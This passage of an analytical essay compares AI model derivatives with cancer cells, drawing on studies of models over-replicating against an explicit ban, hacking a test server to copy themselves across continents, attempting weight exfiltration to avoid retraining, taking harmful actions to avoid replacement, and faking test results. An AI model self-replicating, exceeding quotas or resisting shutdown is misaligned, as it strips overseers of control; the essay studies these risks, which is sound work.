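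This seems the most useful way to put it, and it keeps the 2015 definition of cheating but adds a condition. A cancer cell gains a fitness advantage if we count its descendants during the patient's life, but not if we count them a few generations later. Anyone who says that a cell or a derivative benefits from breaking a rule therefore has to specify when the benefit is measured.

Natural selection may also explain less about tumours than talk of competition suggests. *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations* (Germain, 2012) applies the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less "Darwinian", depending on how faithfully offspring resemble their parents, how much the population varies, whether success comes from an individual's own characteristics or from circumstances, and how far members depend on one another. Cancer cells meet the minimum criteria, but so,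 to some extent, do healthy cells. Germain doubts that tumours can build complex new adaptations over many rounds of selection, and attributes most of their abilities to the existing wiring of healthy cells.

Lean and Plutynski (2015), in *The evolution of failure*, partly agree with Germain but think the focus on single cells is too narrow. Cells in a tumour can do better because of the cells around them, and some tumours seed more new tumours than others, so selection may act on whole tumours late in the disease. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* goes further, allowing for cancer-like processes at other levels, wherever uncontrolled growth among the parts disrupts a larger whole.

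### Cancers that outlive their bodies

A few cancers can outlive the animal they arose in by spreading to others. Canine transmissible venereal tumour passes from dog to dog, and devil facial tumour disease passes between Tasmanian devils through bites. The tumour cells themselves spread, so a sick dog carries descendants of a cell that turned cancerous in another dog. Lean and Plutynski compare the independence of such a cancer to that of a virus. Gardner's original remark applied only to cancers that cannot spread in this way.

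Cancer cells can also outlive their host in a laboratory. In 1951 researchers took cells from the cervical tumour of Henrietta Lacks, who died the same year, and laboratories still grow them as HeLa cells. Biologists had spent decades looking for a human cell line that would grow indefinitely, and most tumour cells still will not grow in culture. Since any tumour has some remote chance of becoming transmissible or ending up in a laboratory, Gardner accepts that ε for cancer cells is negligible rather than exactly zero.

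Cells that escape in either way are no longer members of the body they came from. HeLa cells in a dish have no body to cheat on. A transmissible tumour exploits a series of bodies but belonged only to the first, which makes it more like a parasite. Tumour cell lineages therefore seem to outlast the body they came from only if they stop being members of it.

### Which derivatives can leave descendants?

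An instance of a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, is in much the same position as an ordinary body cell. It doesn't change the stored weights, so its ε is zero unless its outputs are used to train a later model. If a developer trained on conversations that users rated highly, for example, an instance that earned its rating by pretending to have finished a job would contribute more to the next model than one that admitted failure. This is the only obvious way for such an instance to gain by cheating, and it depends entirely on which outputs the developer chooses to train on.

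An animal reserves reproduction for a few germline cells. The derivatives of an open-weight model face no comparable barrier, because anyone can download one and train it further. Any copy can therefore become the parent of new models.

Most derivatives never become parents. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of models on Hugging Face from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One tree starts from a language model in IBM's Granite series and includes 146 derivatives. The IBM model had 18 direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantised versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, though the tree reached five generations. Across the site, quantised versions and adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to become parents, and merges are much rarer than other kinds of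 derivative. So a fine-tune of an open-weight model may have a sizeable ε, while a quantised copy has almost none.

That holds over a year or two, but it may not hold over ten, because developers keep releasing new base models trained from scratch, and users move to them. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off. If the next base model uses nothing from the last one's derivatives, the whole family is a dead end, however many derivatives it has. In that case the germline is the developer's training process, and a derivative enters it only if its outputs, or the methods that produced it, are used in later training.

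An agentic derivative may run on the same weights as its parent, so its descendants would have to inherit something else. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest asking whether an AI system can "become a lineage". They look for ways it could create new instances, pass on its memories, instructions, tools or code, and vary what it passes on, and for pressures that favour some variants over others. An agent that its owner wipes after each task has negligible ε. An agent whose notes and instructions become the starting point for the next one has some, although in Vaid's experiments written notes passed on much less of the habit of cheating than a continuing conversation did.

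The toy formula doesn't quite fit these cases, because its between-body term compares bodies that reproduce as units, and families of derivatives don't. We therefore can't use it to conclude that open-weight derivatives lie above the threshold of one sixth and closed instances below it. The nearest equivalent to competition between bodies would be competition between developers, in which a developer might release fewer models or lose customers if derivatives of its models cause trouble. Nobody has measured that effect.

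### Inheritance among models

Even when a derivative has descendants, it benefits from breaking a rule in the evolutionary sense only if they inherit the breach. Laufer and colleagues studied inheritance by treating the information on each model's Hugging Face page as its DNA. They compared licences, languages, tasks and other labels, giving more weight to rarer terms. Models from the same family resembled one another considerably more than random pairs did.

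Two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent. Organisms that copy themselves with random errors shouldn't show this pattern. Each child differs from the parent by its own errors, so two siblings differ from each other by both sets. The pattern can arise only if siblings tend to change in the same direction.

Licences give the clearest example. Among 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, the licence changed in about 15%. Laufer and colleagues found an ordering of the 20 most common licences in which 84% of the changes ran the same way, broadly from restrictive commercial terms to looser ones. The licence for Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the agreement as well. When a derivative doesn't keep that licence, the new one is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which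 limits what people may use the model for. Some of the people who made this switch have probably broken the parent's terms.

One could call dropping licence conditions cheating, on the theory that a model with fewer conditions attracts more users. Laufer and colleagues suspect that market pressure and developers' habits favour openness more strongly than the fear of legal action discourages it. But their licence figures count mutations, meaning changes between parent and child, not how many descendants each model had. If dropping the conditions gave an advantage, models that did so would have left more descendants than comparable models that kept them.

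A trait can disappear without any selection if changes to it all run in one direction. If models lost a restraint at the rate at which licences change, about 15% per generation, and never regained it, only 44% would still have it after five generations, even if losing it brought no extra copies. Price's full equation has a separate term for changes between parent and offspring. Gardner's version omits that term to isolate the effect of selection, so a study looking for cheating among derivatives would have to measure the two effects separately.

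Labels are also a poor guide to behaviour. About 30% of derivatives have a description that includes a phrase like "automatically generated", so some siblings may look alike only because the same software filled in their pages. A child's description is about half as long as its parent's, which leaves less to compare. A fine-tune can also keep every label it inherited but stop refusing requests that its parent would refuse.

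By Germain's standards, open-weight derivatives look like a minimal Darwinian population. They vary a great deal and partly resemble their parents, but five generations allow little time for adaptations to build up, and a model's popularity probably depends on its publisher's reputation as well as its own qualities. Germain's point about existing wiring also applies, because a fine-tune that will write malware mostly uses skills its parent learned in training and has lost only the tendency to refuse.

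### Who does the selecting?

People decide which AI models to copy, but nobody decides which cells survive in a tumour. In a 2026 PNAS paper on "evolvable AI", Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and people lose control. Experiments with self-copying programs show that ecosystem selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

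*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that breeding AI systems isn't safe. Farmers bred animals for traits that had no effect on how easily people could control them, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may well make control harder.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry had drawn much the same line with Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine*, which contrasts domesticated AI with AI that has "gone feral". They disagree with Müller and colleagues about where current systems fall, and much of the dispute concerns open-weight models. Müller and colleagues argue that because these models are easy to copy, and users, hobbyists and competitors each favour different traits, the situation "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this crowd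 is still breeding the models. Medieval farmers produced their crop varieties without any central plan, and a criminal who selects a model for its skill at hacking is breeding it too. Boudry adds that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that AI systems will all evolve towards one selfish type, just as dog breeds have diverged.

Boudry is right that, so far, people make nearly all the derivatives and choose which ones to keep. But the Hugging Face data count against the last point. Thousands of people working independently have changed models in the same direction on licences, documentation and language, with derivatives increasingly supporting only English. These people may share the same incentives, or just use the same software.

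PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticism, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered it on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also argue that a capacity for deception, even one that comes from ordinary training, gives a system leverage over people and could allow uncontrolled evolution.

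Later that month Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that breeders have always judged by outward behaviour, since nobody who bred dogs knew any genetics. Boudry's more important claim is that a deployed language model has no stake in cheating. Genes have interests, in a loose sense, because their future numbers depend on what they do, whereas for a model "nothing about its future propagation depends on how successfully it 'deceives' anyone".

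This is true of an instance of a closed model whose conversations nobody uses for training. It is much less true of an open-weight fine-tune, because people who like what it does will copy it and build on it, and the next model inherits part of its behaviour. Cheating in the 2015 sense also does not require the cheater to have interests. Still, if people copy a fine-tune precisely because it ignores its developer's rules, they have chosen the benefit it brings, and it seems more natural to say that they, rather than the model, are breaking the rules.

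Cases are harder when the breeder doesn't know what it is breeding. For example, an owner who copies whichever coding agent reports the most passing tests may unintentionally spread the faking of test results. Boudry counts deception as Darwinian only if deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, and if the trait is heritable and benefits the agent in the environment where selection really happens. Boudry thinks the opposite is happening, because AI companies retrain models that deceive. But they can retrain only against the deception they notice. Müller and colleagues compare this kind of imperfect control to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

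## Can a derivative multiply or spread beyond its limits?

A file of model weights cannot copy itself as a cell can, and stays on a disk until a person or a program copies it. A cell contains the machinery for dividing, though biologists disagree about its default state. Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein argue that every cell proliferates by default, whether it lives alone or in an animal, and that the structure of a tissue keeps this proliferation in check. Textbooks usually describe animal cells as resting until their neighbours send growth signals.

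The first foundation, a control on multiplying, may still have an AI counterpart even though a derivative has no tendency to multiply. A virus particle is inert too, but it spreads because it regularly comes into contact with cells that copy it, and a file on a popular website is in a similar position. According to a summary of Hugging Face's figures on baeke.info (2026), all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps software search text, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That is about seven million a day, far more than people could have chosen one at a time. Presumably most came from programs that fetch the file automatically whenever someone installs them.

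Weights don't replicate themselves by default, but some are in environments that copy them by default, so any limit on the number of copies has to act on those environments.

### Who breaks a limit on copying?

The licences of most popular open-weight models barely limit copying. *Hugging Face Hub State 2026* (2026), a count by the vendor MoClaw, found permissive licences on 71.5% of the most downloaded models. The most common, Apache 2.0, lets anyone copy and alter a model as often as they like if they keep the required notices. A derivative can therefore spread to a million computers without breaking its licence, just as cells in a growing embryo can divide many times without being cancerous.

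Some licences restrict who can use a model or pass it on, and a merged derivative may inherit two conflicting sets of conditions. Companies that sell access to a closed model sometimes let customers fine-tune it but keep the resulting weights on their own servers, so customers can't copy them.

People do break these limits. In January 2024 a compressed model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face without the permission of its maker, the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it. Hobbyists then fine-tuned the leaked file and merged it with other models, so a breach of a provider's terms produced descendants that would otherwise not exist.

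That only looks like a fitness advantage from breaking a rule, because the employee who leaked Miqu broke the rule, not the file. If Mistral had published the same weights, there would have been no breach. A cell with a damaged control on division passes the damage to its daughters, whereas Miqu's descendants inherited its weights and not the employee's decision to leak them.

A derivative's qualities might still matter indirectly, because people may be readier to ignore a very good model's terms of use, much as animals spread the seeds of plants with attractive fruit. The model's own derivatives can inherit the qualities that attract people. This would count as cheating only if the breaches themselves gave such models more descendants, and nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

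An agent with access to the controls can exceed a quota, such as a cap on how many instances may run at once, by issuing a command. This makes a quota the limit on numbers that a derivative itself, and not only its user, is most likely to break.

### How quickly derivatives accumulate

Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has more recorded derivatives than any other family. Hugging Face's August 2026 report on open models, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives on the site, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. According to the report, people added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of the year.

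These totals depend heavily on who counts and how. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000, about twice as many. Hugging Face's earlier article, *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, gave over 113,000 for mid-2025. Growth of 180 a day in the first seven months of 2026 would account for the whole rise from there to 151,448, leaving none for the second half of 2025. Either people deleted a great many derivatives or the two counts used different rules.

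The daily rate is more informative than the total. If it is right, the family grew by at least a third between January and the end of July. If every derivative had the same chance of becoming the parent of another, the number of new derivatives per day would also have grown by a third, from 180 to about 240, but it stayed between 180 and 210. This suggests that people mostly start again from Alibaba's own models, which fits the family trees that Laufer and colleagues drew, where few derivatives had children. Healthy tissue also has a steady output from a small source, because stem cells supply working cells that leave no descendants. A tumour's growth would look different, since its new cells go on to divide.

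Not every new entry represents many copies in use. According to the baeke.info summary, no model published in 2026 reached the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of the 25 date from 2022. With fitness defined as lasting copies, a small model from 2022 may be fitter than thousands of recent fine-tunes.

### Agents that start too many copies

An agentic derivative can do some of its own copying. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested 21 models on a realistic computer cluster, with ten trials per model in each setting. In the first setting, the agent was a service answering requests, told to keep its workload at a healthy level as demand rose. The instructions didn't mention replication, but the agent could start copies of itself to share the load. Some copying was the right response, so the researchers measured how often an agent started more copies than the job needed.

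Claude Sonnet 4 and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 both solved the problem in every trial. Over the ten trials, Claude started 20 copies and never more than the job required, while Qwen started 66 and exceeded the requirement every time. A test that recorded only whether an agent can replicate would have scored them equally. Across the experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models had a marked tendency to replicate more than necessary.

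The researchers then forbade the agent to use any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini had replicated in nine of ten trials before the ban, and did so in two of ten under it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped completely. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, running without a reasoning step, still replicated in nine of ten. The paper says that all the Claude models complied, but its results list Claude Sonnet 4 starting 20 copies under the ban, as it had before.

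In another version, the agent was also told that it would be shut down if it failed. o4-mini then replicated in three of ten trials, up from two, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as survival pressure overriding a restraint. One extra trial is too little evidence to support that interpretation.

The runs under the ban come closer to cheating on proliferation than anything a file can do. The services that share the cluster form a whole, and some agents broke an explicit rule by making more copies. But the researchers deliberately wrote a rule that conflicted with the task, since an overloaded service can hardly recover without more capacity. The advantage is also doubtful, because the copies vanish at the end of a trial and an operator who noticed the extra cost would probably switch to a model that started fewer.

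The Claude and OpenAI models ran on their developers' servers, so each new copy of an agent was just another program sending requests to the same weights. The open-weight models ran on the cluster itself, so only their replication could have resembled cell division, and even then the copies were identical.

### Copying onto a new machine

Starting more copies inside a system is easier than setting one up elsewhere. To set one up elsewhere without permission, an agent would need computing power, a copy of the weights, software to run them and a way to keep the copy running. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests these abilities separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well at obtaining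 computing power but unevenly on the rest.

Success on separate steps doesn't show that a system could complete all of them in a row. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence. They gave an agent a single instruction to break into a deliberately weak test server and set up a working model there, along with the software that let it act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. These are the results for the first server:

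| Model | Weights it copied | Refused the task | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 0% | 13% | 13% |
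| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 19% | 33% | 27% |

The models with the highest success rates did not replicate themselves. Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. Opus 4.6 was the best at the task. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded less often, but it did replicate itself.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. Starting from servers that Qwen3.5-122B had already taken over, second-generation attempts succeeded 9% of the time and third-generation attempts 6%, again excluding refusals. If each copy had only one try, the chance of getting through all three generations would be about one in a thousand. But in another run, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.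 They then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. This run shows that such a chain can happen, but not how often it would.

The servers had none of the defences companies normally use, and the agent's instructions named the one to attack. Suitable targets are also scarce, because most machines on the internet lack the specialised processors a large model needs. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

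Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed point in opposite directions. Their review covers systems released up to the middle of 2025, so it misses the jump from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. Developers have since released stronger models, and the success rates in the table are probably too low for today's systems. The people running the test had told the agents to replicate, and any rule the agents broke was one they had been told to break, so the results are evidence of ability but not of willingness.

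### A lineage that shrinks can still last

A system can replicate without its numbers growing. Biologists and epidemiologists ask how many successors each member leaves on average (*R*), counting the member itself if it survives into the next generation. The lineage grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1, unless new members keep arriving from elsewhere.

Suppose each copy leaves 0.5 successors, and people start 10 new copies every generation. The size of the next generation is then

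$$n_{t+1} = 0.5\,n_t + 10$$

Starting from nothing, the numbers run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, and so on towards 20. Starting from 100, they run 60, 40, 30, 25, and fall towards 20 as well. At 20 the population loses 10 copies per generation and receives 10. In general, with *a* arrivals per generation, it settles at

$$n^{*} = \frac{a}{1-R}$$

A population can therefore hold steady at 20 even though its members can't replace themselves, and it would disappear within a few generations if the arrivals stopped. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for a disease that keeps reaching people from animals but spreads poorly from person to person. For derivatives, the arrivals are the new fine-tunes and agents that someone keeps releasing or launching. The size of the population also becomes very sensitive to *R* as *R* approaches 1. With the same 10 arrivals, it settles at 100 if *R* is 0.9 and at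 1,000 if *R* is 0.99, and it grows without limit if *R* is 1.

The agents in Air and colleagues' tests would have had an *R* well below 1 if each copy had made only one attempt, with Qwen3.6-27B at about a third. But a copy that ran for days could try many times, so its *R* in the world would depend on how many suitable machines it found and how soon somebody noticed it, and nobody has measured either.

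Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, work out what happens if agents also help one another. In their model, a population of *N* agents tries to add members over and over again. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, a success adds κ agents per existing agent, and a fraction μ of the agents disappears in the meantime through shutdown, detection or lack of money. The population changes at a rate proportional to

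$$N(\kappa q - \mu)$$

If the agents work independently, the population grows if *q* is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if it is less, whatever its size. If they cooperate, the chance of success may rise with their number, so a small group shrinks while a large group of the same agents grows. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect. Warder Allee and a colleague found in 1932 that goldfish in water containing a toxic form of silver survived longer in groups than alone. Tumour cells may benefit from clustering in a similar way.

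In one worked example, 16 agents have a 10% chance of success and need 20% to break even. Each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%, so the population has to reach about 463 agents before it can grow. Crawley and Tanaka chose these values for illustration, and the threshold is very sensitive to them. They also fitted the benefit of cooperation to OpenAI's published results on a software security test, and got estimates from 0.025 to 0.069, compared with 0.035 in the example. The lowest estimate gives a threshold of about 1,780 agents, and the highest gives about 90. Each estimate rests on three data points, for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. If coordination becomes a bottleneck, adding agents may stop helping before the population can grow, in which case there is no threshold.

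The model is still useful as an argument about testing. A developer who showed that 16 agents cannot sustain themselves might still not know whether 10,000 could, and OpenAI ran roughly that many together on a single mathematical problem in 2026.

Crawley and Tanaka leave the arrivals that matter out of the resupply calculation. If we add 10 new agents per interval to a population of independent agents that would otherwise have a net loss of half its members each interval, the population settles at 20, as before. If the agents cooperate, new arrivals could push the population past the threshold above which it sustains itself without them, provided that until then people keep launching agents faster than the population loses them.

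### Has it happened outside a test?

Nobody appears to have documented an AI system that copied itself to new machines on its own initiative, outside a test, and whose copies then did the same. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although models' measured ability to do it had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Crawley and Tanaka also say that nobody has yet observed a self-sustaining population.

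The closest case is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to Crawley and Tanaka, agents running inside OpenAI set up a message board, used it to share weaknesses they had found, and coordinated unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems. Crawley and Tanaka count this as growth because agents already running joined in. In biological terms, it was more like recruitment than reproduction, since OpenAI had started the agents and the behaviour spread among them.

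*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that self-replicating AI will come soon, but calls the threat less novel than it seems. Self-spreading malware has existed for decades, and a criminal who released a replicating agent would be extending that practice. Such an agent would multiply beyond the limits set by the owners of the machines it reached, but not beyond any limit of its own system. It would be a parasite on those machines, as a transmissible tumour is on the next dog it infects.

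### Is leaving different from multiplying?

In the body, invasion and metastasis are clearly different from proliferation. Maley and colleagues' sixth foundation, proximity, requires cells to stay with their tissue, and a cell can break this rule without dividing, by crawling out. Conversely, a benign tumour grows without invading other tissue.

A program moves a derivative to another machine by copying its files there, which adds a copy unless something deletes the original. Leaving and multiplying are therefore nearly the same act for a derivative, although they are separate abilities in a cell.

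The distinction between multiplying and spreading holds up better if we count running systems instead of files. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, copying weights or moving a system enlarges the population only once there is an additional active system that can help add more. An agent that restarts itself on another machine and leaves nothing running on the first has spread without multiplying. A stolen file that nobody runs resembles a tumour cell that has reached a distant organ and lies dormant there, sometimes for years.

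A quota limits the number of copies, while a boundary limits where they may run. In Zhang and colleagues' first setting, agents exceeded the quota without spreading. In their second, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the surest way to keep it available was to set up a separate deployment that the process did not control. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in seven of ten trials, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 never did. The new deployment was still on the same cluster, so this looks more like invasion of neighboring tissue than metastasis. Its effect on an agent's survival belongs with the second foundation, controlled cell death. Air and colleagues' chain across three continents is closer to metastasis, although the researchers had set up all four machines.

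Distance matters much less to software than to cells, since agents in Canada and India can exchange messages in a fraction of a second. An agent that leaves its assigned machine keeps the benefits of cooperation, but the people entitled to stop it may no longer be able to. For software, the equivalent of staying close therefore seems to be staying under somebody's control. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it publishes the weights, so a derivative cannot break the rule by running on a stranger's computer.

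The rule is strict for a closed model, and there is some evidence that a model might break it. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to send its own weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The researchers had set up the opportunity, and no weights actually left.

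In some successful runs of the replication tests, the agent worked out that its model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded a fresh copy to the new machine instead of sending its own weights. Nobody had suggested this, and only instructions and software left the first machine. Cancer has no equivalent. If a fine-tuned agent downloaded its public parent in this way, the new copy would lack whatever the fine-tuning had changed, so the lineage would spread without its mutation.

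## Can a derivative avoid being shut down or withdrawn?

A cell carries a programme for its own death, and cancers commonly disable it. An AI model has no such programme for a derivative to disable. Its weights don't age or check themselves for damage, and they last until somebody deletes them. The second foundation, controlled cell death, can therefore apply to a derivative only if we treat the people who end models as part of the mechanism. A derivative then cheats by persisting after they decide to end it.

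Ending a model can mean stopping an instance, retiring the model so that customers can no longer use it (though the company may keep the weights), or deleting every copy of the weights. Only deletion is final, because anyone who still has the weights can start new instances. A cell's machinery and genes break down together when it dies, so the distinction hardly arises for cells.

### Recalling a published model

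In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a fine-tuned version of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, and deleted it within hours because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Android Authority reported that the team apologised and said it was completing the test. But several people had already downloaded the model, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, had just begun to offer it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", and later published toxicity test results for it.

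Something similar happened in 2025 with VibeVoice, Microsoft's text-to-speech system, which builds on a small Qwen model and can produce a 90-minute conversation between four speakers. Microsoft published it on 25 August. Eleven days later, the company said on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the code. A copy of the larger version was still on Hugging Face in August 2026, on a page also called *VibeVoice*. Its uploader credits another user's re-upload as the source.

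Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody has a reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies. They note that when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users excessively, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. The company could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. Withdrawing a model from the main websites still makes it harder to find. Casper and colleagues put more hope in steps before publication, such as giving outsiders partial access first and watching for unexpected uses.

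Recall fails because a single remaining copy is enough to restore the rest. Suppose 1,000 people hold a copy and each deletes it with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance that no copy remains is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Oncologists have the same difficulty with a treatment that kills nearly all of a tumour. The real odds are worse for a model, because the people who want to keep it are the least likely to cooperate.

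This isn't cheating by the four-question test, even if we accept the developer and its users as a whole and the withdrawal as a shared rule. People broke the rule, not the model, as with the leaked Miqu model. The model also gained no advantage over its rivals. A cell that doesn't die when it should has an advantage because its neighbours die on schedule, but open-weight models have no schedule, and the ones that nobody tried to withdraw are still on people's disks too. Open models usually fall out of use because people stop running them and building on them.

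### Fine-tunes and merges that depend on a parent

A merged derivative can preserve a model that everyone has deleted. Suppose a hobbyist averages the weights of model *A*, which its developer then withdraws, with those of model *B*, which remains public. Each weight in the merged model *M* is

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + B), \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = 2M - B$$

If a weight is 0.8 in *A* and 0.2 in *B*, a merge that averages the two models sets it to 0.5. Doubling 0.5 and subtracting 0.2 gives back 0.8, so anyone who has the merge and *B*, and knows how the models were merged, can reconstruct *A* apart from small rounding errors. There may be no case of anybody doing this on purpose, but a complete recall of *A* would still have to include its merges.

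A full fine-tune can run without its parent model, but an adapter is useless if no copy of its parent remains.

Fine-tunes that a company hosts are in an even weaker position, because customers never receive the weights. According to OpenAI's list of retirements, fine-tuned versions shut down on the same schedule as their base models. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counts six fine-tuned entries among the seventeen. It also reports that OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, after which customers can't repeat their fine-tuning there on a newer model.

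How long a derivative stays available depends more on its host than on its own qualities. OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Fine-tuned versions will presumably go with it. Microsoft also hosts fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and plans to keep them running until 31 March. Those versions would last eleven weeks longer because their owners chose a different supplier, which breaks no rule.

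### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users can also keep a closed model in service by objecting to its retirement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after protests. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In announcing the decision, OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to classify them. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 11,613 asked OpenAI to restore or maintain access, and 976 asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently, such as open weights. The campaign was still going in October. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), describes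 one supporter's proposal that OpenAI release the weights of retired models as an archive, without the training data or methods. Others had started to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, but without the weights they could only imitate the model's behaviour.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead users to oppose its retirement. If that is right, GPT-4o comes closer to cheating than either of Microsoft's withdrawn models. OpenAI decides when to retire each model in its fleet, but users' attachment kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. OpenAI also regarded some of that attachment as a fault and, according to Wu, listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among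 GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, the most common type of reason.

Later models may have inherited the trait. In its announcement, OpenAI credited feedback from GPT-4o's users with shaping the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But warmth is not the same as flattery or dependence, and OpenAI chose which parts to carry over. The posts come from people who had joined a campaign, so they are poor evidence of why the company relented. OpenAI said it did so because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and liked GPT-4o's conversational style. So the third question, whether the model lasted longer because of a broken rule, has no clear answer. It is also hard to say what harm the extra six months did to the fleet.

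### Is a preserved model dormant or alive?

Anthropic has met some of the demands that campaigners made of OpenAI. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its retirement and record any preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. It still retires models, because the cost of offering them to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number.

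If fitness means lasting copies or descendants, a stored model is not extinct. But it has no running instances, and nobody outside the company can fine-tune or merge it, so "dormant" seems the better word. The nearest biological case may be a line of cells in a laboratory freezer, which will grow again only if somebody thaws it. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the promise as a first step and also wanted practical ways to preserve access. Anthropic says on its *Model deprecations* page that it hopes to make past models public again at some point.

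Claude Opus 3 is still in use, on a smaller scale and with its owner's permission. Anthropic formally retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to programmers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every released model, so models that resisted replacement gain nothing over those that didn't. If anything, the policy should reduce what a model could gain by resisting. It can still be read as a reward for cheating, because Anthropic's first reason for it is that some Claude models, in tests where they faced replacement and had no other recourse, took harmful actions to prevent it. But Claude Sonnet 3.6 gets the same storage, and its comments on its own retirement were mostly neutral. Opus 3, which received the most, told its interviewers it was "at peace with my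 own retirement". Anthropic picked it largely for its character, which many users and researchers liked.

### Agents that carry on after an order to stop

Only an agentic derivative can itself act to avoid being stopped. The order to stop usually reaches it as text, and it may have to carry out the order itself. It therefore resembles a cell more closely than the other kinds do, since a cell often receives a death signal from outside and then takes itself apart.

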